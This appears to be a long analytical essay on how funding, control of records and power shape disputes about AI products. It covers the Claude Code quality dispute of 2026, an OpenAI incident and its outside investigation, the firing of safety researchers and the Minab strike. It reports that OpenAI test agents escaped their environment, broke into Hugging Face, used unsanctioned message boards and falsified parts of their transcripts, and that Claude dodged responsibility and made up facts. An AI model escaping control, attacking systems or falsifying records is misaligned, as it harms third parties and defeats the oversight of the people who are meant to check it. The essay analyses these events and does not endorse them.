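Holman and Bruner's model doesn't require the funder to want a profit. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe might fund researchers who build scenarios to bring out an AI model's worst behaviour. Even if all of them were honest, the field would still end up with many such tests and few measurements of ordinary use. A foundation enthusiastic about AI could produce the opposite imbalance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted ties to four companies but not to foundations or campaign groups, so their figures can't show how often this happens.

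Companies already apply the argument about funding to their critics. When the Campaign for Accountability published work critical of Google, the company questioned it because Oracle had funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that Google was thereby accepting that funding can distort research. By the same reasoning, anyone who distrusts a study because Google paid for it should have some doubts about one that Oracle paid for.

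Company money and charitable money can be hard to tell apart. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma and Oil Tactics*, an article in Tech Policy Press, accuses social media and AI companies of laundering their influence through philanthropic fronts. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. This shows that a wealthy donor was choosing among researchers, but it would take further evidence to show that he was doing so on Google's behalf.

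Some academics want to refuse company money altogether. *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)* describes a letter in which more than 800 academics ask universities to stop taking fossil-fuel money for climate research. Abdalla and Abdalla favour ending or severely limiting financial ties with technology companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) reject a complete separation because researchers often can't get the data they need without a company's help. A ban that covered only company money would also give the remaining funders more say over which methods survive. Public agencies could instead extend Holman and Bruner's rule to every funder with a stake in the answer, giving researchers no extra credit for work funded by a company, a rival or a campaign.

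## The Claude Code dispute of 2026 from first complaint to admission

Paying customers, rather than funded researchers, produced the main evidence in the dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The assistant reads and edits a program's files and runs commands, sometimes for half an hour without supervision. In early March 2026 users began to complain that it had become careless and forgetful. Seven weeks later Anthropic admitted that the product had got worse, but its explanation only partly matches the claims of its best-known critics.

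People had some reason to doubt the first complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that users notice a product's flaws more as they grow accustomed to it. Willison (2025) had observed that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, though he was reporting an exception, a botched update that made Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a blog post, lists four earlier waves of complaints in eight months, each ending with Anthropic acknowledging a fault. The list may leave out complaints that came to nothing, but it makes a fifth wave more credible.

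### The report from AMD

On April 2 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chip maker AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on GitHub, where developers report software faults. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". The complaint was based on Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which covered 6,852 sessions between January 30 and April 1. Those sessions included 234,760 tool calls (steps in which Claude reads a file, edits one or runs a command). Vanik had Claude analyse the session logs and write the text.

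His main measure was how many files Claude read for each edit it made, since an assistant that edits without reading is guessing.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik also estimated how much Claude reasoned. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and each stored block of reasoning carries a coded signature. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, signature and text lengths had a correlation of 0.97, so he could estimate the length of hidden text from its signature. The median block shrank by an estimated 67%, from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to about 720 in late February.

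Some of the other numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A script that detected phrases Claude used when trying to stop early or dodge responsibility fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Vanik had added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script may have never fired earlier only because it did not exist yet. He also estimated that his usage would have cost $345 at API prices in February and $42,121 in March. However, he had greatly increased the number of sessions he ran at once, and the February figure can't be complete, because it is based on 1,498 requests in a month when he typed 5,608 prompts.

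The counts of reads and edits are more reliable, since a simple program could repeat them on the same logs. Their weakness is the small baseline. If 72 edits were 6.2% of the total, Claude made only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with about 14,000 in the second.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and reposted his answer on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. He thanked Laurenzo for the care she had taken, then disputed her main conclusion.

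Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's reasoning from users in March. Cherny said this changed only the display, not how the model reasoned. He said most people didn't look at the reasoning, and Claude Code responded faster when it didn't have to prepare summaries of it. Users could turn the summaries back on. The stored transcripts also left out the hidden reasoning, so when Claude analysed them, it might have concluded that the model hadn't reasoned at all.

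Cherny accepted that two other changes would have affected how much Claude reasoned. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had switched to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn. He said this generally worked better than a fixed budget. On March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account), the company had lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium, which he considered a good balance of intelligence, waiting time and cost for most users. A dialog had told users about the new default and let them opt out. He said that anyone who wanted more reasoning could raise the effort or switch off adaptive thinking, and that Anthropic would test a high default for Team and Enterprise customers.

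Cherny's point about hidden reasoning was specific and easy to check, as a charge of contamination should be. But it doesn't explain the fall in February, because all the reasoning in Vanik's logs was visible until March 4. Hiding text also can't change a count of the files Claude opened. Vanik's estimates do support Cherny's claim that hiding the reasoning didn't reduce it. The median was about 560 characters just before the hiding began and about 600 once it was complete.

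Cherny was also right that Anthropic had disclosed the effort change. Anthropic's release notes for March 4 announced the medium default for Max and Team subscribers, so *The Claude Code Nerf* was wrong that no release notes mentioned it. But one programmer on Hacker News reported losing perhaps a day of work before learning of the change.

Anthropic closed the GitHub complaint as "completed" within a day of the first press coverage. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo answered that her team had already been using maximum effort and that it hadn't helped. On Hacker News, Cherny asked users for examples, and one user sent five session numbers. Cherny found that the effort had been high throughout these sessions, but that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a software version number. He now suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns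 too little reasoning, and advised switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the sessions soon reported similarly poor results.

### The charge of concealment

Vanik, posting on Hacker News as "noxa", made the more serious accusation that Anthropic had made the amount of reasoning depend on how busy its servers were, "redacted the thinking so no one could notice", and then cut the reasoning to about a tenth. He said he had seen this with maximum effort on and adaptive thinking off. If so, neither of Cherny's two changes would explain it.

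If Anthropic gave speed as its reason but really wanted to hide a cut, it acted in bad faith even on the narrow definition. The evidence for that motive was mostly timing. Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning the day after it lowered the default effort, which fits a cover-up but also fits a company making several changes to speed up its product. The setting's name includes the date February 12, which suggests that Anthropic planned it before the wave of complaints. Other commenters proposed a third motive, stopping competitors from training their models on Claude's reasoning.

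Vanik's data don't support the strongest parts of the charge. A fall from 2,200 characters to 600 leaves 27%, not a tenth. Vanik himself reported that after March 8 Claude reasoned more during American working hours (a median of 589 characters) than at other times (485), though one might expect the opposite if Anthropic were rationing reasoning by load. He pointed instead to dips at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when home internet use is high. Load may explain those dips, but a few of the 24 hours would be low by chance.

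Whatever its purpose, hiding the reasoning did make it harder for customers to notice a cut.

### Bad benchmarks and incomplete denials

On April 12 the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on the company's accuracy benchmark, and called this proof of a downgrade. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, replied that the first run had used six tasks and the second thirty, VentureBeat reported. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. This comparison, which anyone could check, removed nearly all of the apparent drop, but it was not evidence that Claude Code was fine.

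Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites another set of figures that doesn't show a decline. The security company Veracode found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models did so in about 30%, which is a reason to prefer them for secure code.

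Anthropic's staff denied the broadest accusations. Cherny replied "This is false" to the claim that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code. On April 11 his colleague Thariq Shihipar said that Anthropic doesn't degrade its models to cope with demand, and that it had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. But the day before, Anthropic had released a fix for a fault that made Claude forget its own reasoning. When Axios asked about the complaints for an April 16 article, the company pointed to an old post by Cherny about the effort setting. Shihipar and the press office may not have known about the fault, or may not have connected it with the complaints. Even so, users argued for almost two weeks without knowing about a fault that Anthropic's engineers had already found.

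### The postmortem of April 23

Anthropic finally described the fault in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem (an engineering account of what went wrong) that named three changes.

| Change | Dates given by Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster answers, "slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
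| Faulty deletion of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The second change contained a programming mistake. After a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete old reasoning once to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic believes the mistake also used up customers' allowances faster than normal.

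The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see what each line did. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic gave several reasons for missing the problems. Many of its staff weren't using the public version of Claude Code. The deletion fault appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Human and automated reviewers had both passed the faulty code. Early complaints looked much like the usual grumbling after any release. These reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic also didn't say how many users each change had affected.

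At least one date, the April 7 reversal, is wrong for many customers. VentureBeat had reported that the reversal covered Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic's release notes for April 22 show that Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got the high default back only then. For them, the first change lasted seven weeks instead of five, which contradicts Anthropic's claim that it had resolved everything by April 20.

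Anthropic also wrote in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Willison (2026) agreed that the models were not to blame, and nobody has produced good evidence that Anthropic altered them. But Anthropic had deliberately chosen a default that was slightly less intelligent in its own tests. Most users who said "Claude got worse" meant the product they were paying for, so a denial about the models addressed only part of their complaint.

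### Which claims held up

| Claim | Position after the postmortem |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse for some users | Confirmed |
| Anthropic lowered the default effort | Disclosed in March, conceded by Cherny, then called a mistake |
| Reasoning had fallen 67% by late February | Partly conceded: Cherny named adaptive thinking as a cause, but nobody outside has tested the size of the fall |
| Adaptive thinking left some turns without reasoning | Conceded by Cherny as likely, missing from the postmortem |
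| Hiding the reasoning reduced it | Denied, and Vanik's estimates fit the denial |
| Anthropic hid the reasoning to conceal a cut | Untested; Anthropic gave speed as its reason |
| Anthropic cut reasoning when demand was high | Denied; the evidence for it is weak |
| Anthropic deliberately degraded its models | Denied; no good evidence for it |

The dates of Anthropic's three changes don't match the decline in the AMD report, although many people took the postmortem as vindication of the report. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in the report "align closely" with the three causes, but most of the decline came before the first change, which began on March 4. Claude read 5.2 files per edit in the week of February 9, 2.8 in the next week and 3.2 in the one after, so roughly four-fifths of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had already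 happened. Vanik's data end on April 1, only six days after the second change and two weeks before the third. A lower default effort level also wouldn't have affected a team that had set the effort to maximum.

Adaptive thinking is the obvious explanation for the February decline, since Vanik's baseline for reasoning ends the day before Anthropic introduced it. But Opus 4.6 also came out that month, so he may have been comparing two models. A change in the work may also have contributed, because engineers need to read more code when they start on an unfamiliar part of a program. Vanik's extra sessions came mostly in March, too late to explain the drop. Anthropic could separate these explanations by giving the same tasks to both models, with adaptive thinking on and off.

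The engineering blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) suggests that the deletion fault may have caused the turns in which Cherny saw no reasoning. The fault was active at the time, but Anthropic said it discarded reasoning that Claude had already done. Cherny said Claude had produced none on those turns, and his finding remains unexplained.

It is also unclear why Anthropic lowered the default. The company told Axios that a shortage of computing power had nothing to do with it, though the shortage was real. In late March Anthropic had openly tightened usage limits at busy hours "to manage growing demand", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that it had planned for tenfold growth and seen about eightyfold. Gergely Orosz, in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, points out that weakening Claude Code conveniently reduced the load. Cherny had mentioned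 cost as well as waiting time. But Anthropic restored high effort in April, before the large expansion of capacity it announced in May, which counts against the shortage as the motive. It also counts against *The Claude Code Nerf*, which had argued on April 7 that the company couldn't afford to give subscribers full reasoning.

### What moved Anthropic

Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback from inside Claude Code or "posted specific, reproducible examples online". Cherny's exchange on Hacker News also suggests that specific examples helped. He responded to an analysis of 234,760 tool calls by explaining the settings, but five sessions led him to change his diagnosis within hours. A falling ratio of reads to edits shows only that something has changed, whereas an engineer can look up a single session in the company's records and see its settings and where the reasoning stopped.

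The Register, a technology news site, covered the AMD report on April 6. The coverage can hardly have started Anthropic's search for the deletion fault, because the search took more than a week and the fix came on April 10, so engineers were probably looking by April 3. The coverage may have had more influence on the effort setting. Complaints about the new default had begun soon after March 4, but Anthropic reversed it for business customers only on April 7, the day after the article, although Cherny's reply had promised only a test. Anthropic says it acted after hearing from more customers, which may be true, but the publicity may have led those customers to speak up.

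Cancellations are harder to assess. Several users said they had left, but Anthropic didn't publish subscriber numbers, and its revenue was growing very quickly. It released the postmortem on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, after critical articles in Fortune and Axios and with a stock market listing in prospect. That was also three days after what Anthropic regarded as the last fix, which is a normal time to publish a postmortem. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted by LeadDev, welcomed the postmortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first problem. The timing is consistent with both concern about reputation and a wish to finish the investigation first, and internal messages might show which mattered more.

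Few customers could check the claims against their own records. By Vanik's account, Claude Code deleted stored transcripts after 20 days unless the user changed a setting. Someone who read about the report on April 6 could therefore look back only to about March 17, after the default had been lowered and the reasoning hidden. Vanik wrote that such users had "only memories to go off of". He had lost most of his own January logs, which is one reason his baseline is so short.

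In July AMD announced that it would use Claude across its software and engineering teams, and that Anthropic would install up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips (Fortune, 2026). Cherny appeared the same month on an AMD podcast, *Agentic AI and the Future of Software Development* (2026). AMD presumably found Claude good enough by then, but it also had a reason to please Anthropic, which was now a large customer. The deal is not evidence of why Claude began reading fewer files in February.

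## Who controls the records and the people who know

When a Claude Code user sent in five session numbers, Anthropic could look up the sessions in its own records. Most customers could no longer look up their early sessions, because Claude Code had deleted their older transcripts.

Anthropic had more power over evidence, meaning the ability to decide which records exist, who sees them and who may speak about them. A vendor uses this power when it chooses how long to keep its logs and which outsiders may read them. If it lets investigators in, it can limit their scope, for example to one week or one model, and redact their report before publication. It also employs most of the people who understand the records, and can discipline or dismiss them.

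A vendor decides how long to store its logs and who can read them, even when they contain evidence that may count against it. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't imply bad faith. Somebody has to decide how long to store logs, and a company that let every critic read its customers' chats would do more harm than most hidden faults do.

Companies can use contracts to control what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released former staff from the promise. While such a promise is in force, former employees will probably keep quiet whether they have nothing bad to report or a great deal, so their silence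 has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence either way.

### Users and junior staff who are not believed

People without records can offer only their own testimony. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than she deserves. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her partner, but the dead man's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

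Fricker's central cases involve prejudice about social identity, such as sex, race or class. She also allows for narrower prejudices, for example when a journal's referees look down on a research method. An honest mistake, such as doubting a speaker for good reason and turning out to be wrong, is not an injustice in Fricker's sense.

Suppose that one in ten complaints about a model getting worse is right. A support engineer who gives each complaint a 10% chance of being right is judging them accurately, even though she will doubt some users who are right. If women's complaints are right just as often but she gives them only a 5% chance, she does those women an injustice. A manager does a junior tester the same injustice if he doubts her warning because of her rank, when junior testers' warnings have been as reliable as anyone else's.

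Ordinary distrust explains most of what happened to Claude Code's users. Anthropic's engineers had heard similar grumbling after other releases, and many early complaints came without logs. Stella Laurenzo of AMD got a detailed answer within a week, but she had both a senior job and a large analysis of session logs, so it is unclear from her case which mattered. A vendor could test this by sending its support staff identical complaints under different names and job titles.

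Distrust can turn into prejudice, however. For Fricker, a prejudiced judgement resists counter-evidence, usually because the person making it has an emotional stake in it. An engineer may reasonably start out thinking "users always think the model got worse", but it is not reasonable to keep saying so after the company's own logs have confirmed several complaints. Fricker also describes people whom nobody asks for information. An inquiry that interviews a vendor's senior engineers but none of its users or support staff could miss a fault even if it believes everyone it interviews.

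### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21, and eight days later it agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

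Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in unusual detail.

| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, after an original plan for two days |
| Period in scope | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the data from July 7 onwards |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI asked them to add |
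| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |

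The investigators didn't examine two things OpenAI had said publicly: that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after July 13. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Their report would look much the same whether this was OpenAI's only such incident or its tenth, so it can't help anyone tell which is true. The narrow scope is no reason to distrust their answers to the questions they did take on.

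On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of 1,196, which it had picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

The investigators then tested whether the new set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The test would have exposed a set that left out many of the busiest agents. But the board's contents also came from OpenAI, so the test couldn't have revealed an agent missing from both.

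Readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Wijk and colleagues therefore stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. One note marks missing details about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the attack. OpenAI also let them publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report had contained over a hundred. Readers must still trust someone about what is missing, but they can trust the investigators instead of the company.

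The investigators had an interest of their own, because METR can't do its work without good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. A company that decides whether investigators can return has influence over them even if it doesn't pay them. But the investigators also reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, which somebody trying to please the company would have been less likely to publish.

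Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. It produced well over a thousand pages, which they could only spot-check. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

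The findings that people checked by hand are therefore more reliable than the report's general impressions of the agents' behavior. Repeating the analysis with another company's model would have helped, since that model would be less likely to make the same mistakes. But OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

Even with these limits, outsiders could partly fill gaps in the vendor's account. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report, published the same day, left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't print the prompt either, but they said the instructions allowed only one way of completing each task. OpenAI did concede in its report that it hadn't known about the breach until about a week after it happened,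 and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Whether the investigation set a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigations, but Senator Richard Blumenthal was much less impressed. In a letter to Altman on September 9, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. By then, other researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had given the investigators data about that site, whether it had refused any of their requests, and whether they had seen the logs for the whole operation.

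Much of this repeats what the investigators had already disclosed. "A single week" describes the data fairly, although the official period was 18 days. Blumenthal was asking questions, not reporting findings, and he was also promoting his own bill to require independent audits. But the investigators confirm his main point, that OpenAI set the dates. Their report describes several requests that OpenAI granted, but it doesn't list every request they made, so his question about refused requests is also a good one.

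The precedent is better than most product disputes, in which no outsider sees the vendor's logs, but worse than an inquiry that can choose its own dates and demand documents. Its value also depends heavily on which version other companies copy. If they offer two days and a few hundred transcripts of their own choosing, as OpenAI first did, investigators will learn much less.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

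Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI during the investigation. About five weeks after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues who worked on safety, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. It reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). On October 9 OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute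 over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI was answering *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to its safety oversight bodies that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published the day before. In it, they deny acting outside their jobs or leaking a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They had heard a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, but say that nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

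Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that the company was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says that senior people supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

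OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees it dismissed. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it hasn't said which policies the three broke, what information was involved or who received it.

The researchers write that they followed the "working norms of the time", while OpenAI says they broke clear policies. These accounts could both be true if the written rules were stricter than common practice. It would then matter whether OpenAI enforced those rules equally. If staff on other teams had shared similar material, keeping them on would be good evidence that the stated reason wasn't the real one, while dismissing them too would make OpenAI's account much stronger.

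Some public facts are weak evidence about the motive. Three weeks before the news broke, Blumenthal's letter had cited a post by Korbak in a passage about Astra's reasoning becoming harder to monitor. That timing fits retaliation, but the three researchers quote "Jakub", presumably OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as saying publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was getting worse. They also say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. Expressing concern about safety publicly was therefore not enough on its own to get somebody fired.

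The policies as they stood in August, Korbak's messages to METR and Wang's requests to the IT department would probably settle most of this dispute. OpenAI has all of them. METR presumably has Korbak's messages too, but if they do contain confidential information, publishing them would spread it further.

OpenAI's refusal to give details is weak evidence, because employers often withhold the reasons for a dismissal, whether or not it was fair, to protect privacy and avoid lawsuits. Privacy is a weaker reason now that the three have published their own accounts, but OpenAI could still have trade secrets to protect. It could protect them and still let an independent lawyer read the file and report whether the policies were clear.

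The dismissals may affect later evidence even if they were justified. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying this, and no one has measured that fear, but employees who don't know what they're allowed to share would be sensible to tell outsiders less. Silence from OpenAI's safety staff would then be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. On September 12, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. That access will be less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them.

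### The complaint about economic research

A company can also withhold its researchers' findings. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, described in his farewell message a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI.

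OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was itself putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the economics team's work was rigorous and covered possible disruption as well as benefits.

Kwon's argument supports doing more than research, but it doesn't explain why a finished paper should stay unpublished, if any did. Every research group drops some papers that aren't good enough, so the complaint is hard to assess without the drafts. It depends on whether OpenAI dropped unfavourable papers more often than favourable ones of similar quality. Outsiders could estimate this if the company announced each study before seeing its results, because they could then see which ones were never published.

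### What silence can show

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under ideal conditions, every seller except the worst gains by disclosing its quality. Suppose ten vendors have failure rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and each can prove its rate at no cost. If none of them publishes, customers assume each has the average rate, 5.5%. The five vendors with rates of 5% or less then gain by publishing. Customers now know that the silent vendors average 8%, so those at 6% and 7% publish too. The average among the rest rises to 9%, so the vendor at 8% publishes, and then to 9.5%, so the vendor at 9% does too. Only the vendor at 10% stays silent, and customers can infer its rate from its silence.

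In practice, vendors with good results may stay silent too, because publishing often has drawbacks and customers may not know whether the vendor has the record at all. People can also be too trusting. When Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested a similar situation in a laboratory, players who received no information weren't suspicious enough of those who had withheld it.

The more often vendors with nothing to hide also stay silent, the closer the likelihood ratio of silence comes to 1.

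In the table, an outsider starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a product has a serious fault. The vendor then declines to release its logs. (The numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Silence if faulty | Silence if fine | Ratio | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the logs would be easy | 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| The vendor has released similar logs when they looked good | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 45% |
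| Privacy law nearly always prevents release | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |

A refusal to release records can be fairly strong evidence against the holder or almost none, depending on what else could explain it. Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, and security is a good reason to withhold instructions that would help someone repeat an attack. The holder may also be waiting for an inquiry to finish, or may never have kept the record.

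Outsiders can check whether a vendor's stated reason for withholding records covers everything it withholds. Privacy may prevent a vendor from publishing chats, but it seldom prevents it from publishing a count of them. Security may rule out a public report but still allow a confidential one. OpenAI kept its transcripts from the public but showed them to the METR and Redwood investigators, and most vendors with a real secret could do the same. The stated reason explains less of a vendor's silence if the vendor rejects every such compromise or cites privacy only when the records are unflattering. Outsiders should judge critics who withhold their data in the same way.

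### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*. US forces were using Maven, an AI-assisted command and intelligence system that runs on software from Palantir. Tom O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

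The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July. The Pentagon hadn't released them by November 26.

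Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from leaks. Shrivastav credits a Bloomberg investigation with revealing that outdated intelligence, rushed targeting, reliance on AI and deep cuts to civilian-protection teams all contributed. The title of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is much stronger than its summary, which lists the AI system as one of three contributing factors. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives a similar account. All three articles appear to describe the same unreleased findings, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

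According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. This may be true, but outsiders can learn little from it while the Pentagon keeps the records that could contain such evidence. Palantir may not be free to publish them either.

Palantir's denial is also compatible with the leaks. If Maven correctly displayed an old record that still listed the school as a military site, for instance, the software worked as designed and the people who relied on it made a terrible mistake. Former officials told Newsweek something similar about the war in general, saying that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do but the humans may have been unable to keep up. Whether a system is "at fault" when it speeds up targeting beyond people's ability to check it depends partly on what "at fault" means.

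The Pentagon's silence doesn't help decide between these explanations. If the leaks are right, the findings about old intelligence and staff cuts would embarrass the Pentagon, so it would have a motive to withhold them whether or not the software failed. It may also have an innocent reason, since the fighting was still going on in November and a full report might show Iran how American forces choose targets. Security is a less convincing reason for withholding how many staff were checking for civilians, or for refusing to show members of Congress a classified version.

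In this case even an AI vendor may be an outsider. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The military's records of what Maven's operators saw that day might show whether the system introduced an error or passed on an old one.

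## What decides the outcome of a dispute

The Pentagon holds the records of the Minab strike, and it also decides whether American forces keep using Maven in the same way. It therefore has power over outcomes, meaning that it can decide what happens about a dispute whatever the evidence shows. A vendor normally has this power over its own product, because nobody else can change a default setting or withdraw a feature. Customers, courts and regulators can sometimes take the decision away from the vendor.

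### Telling power from evidence

After a dispute, the winners usually say the evidence was on their side, and the losers say the winners had more power. To help separate these explanations, we can ask whether the outcome would have changed if only the evidence had been different, and whether it would have changed if only the parties' power had been different.

Suppose a hospital complains that a transcription tool invents sentences, and the vendor fixes the tool within a week. The evidence mattered if the vendor would have done nothing had the hospital's recordings shown no fault. The hospital's size also mattered if the vendor would have ignored equally good recordings from a small clinic.

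| Would different evidence have changed the outcome? | Would different power have changed it? | What decided |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Evidence |
| No | Yes | Power |
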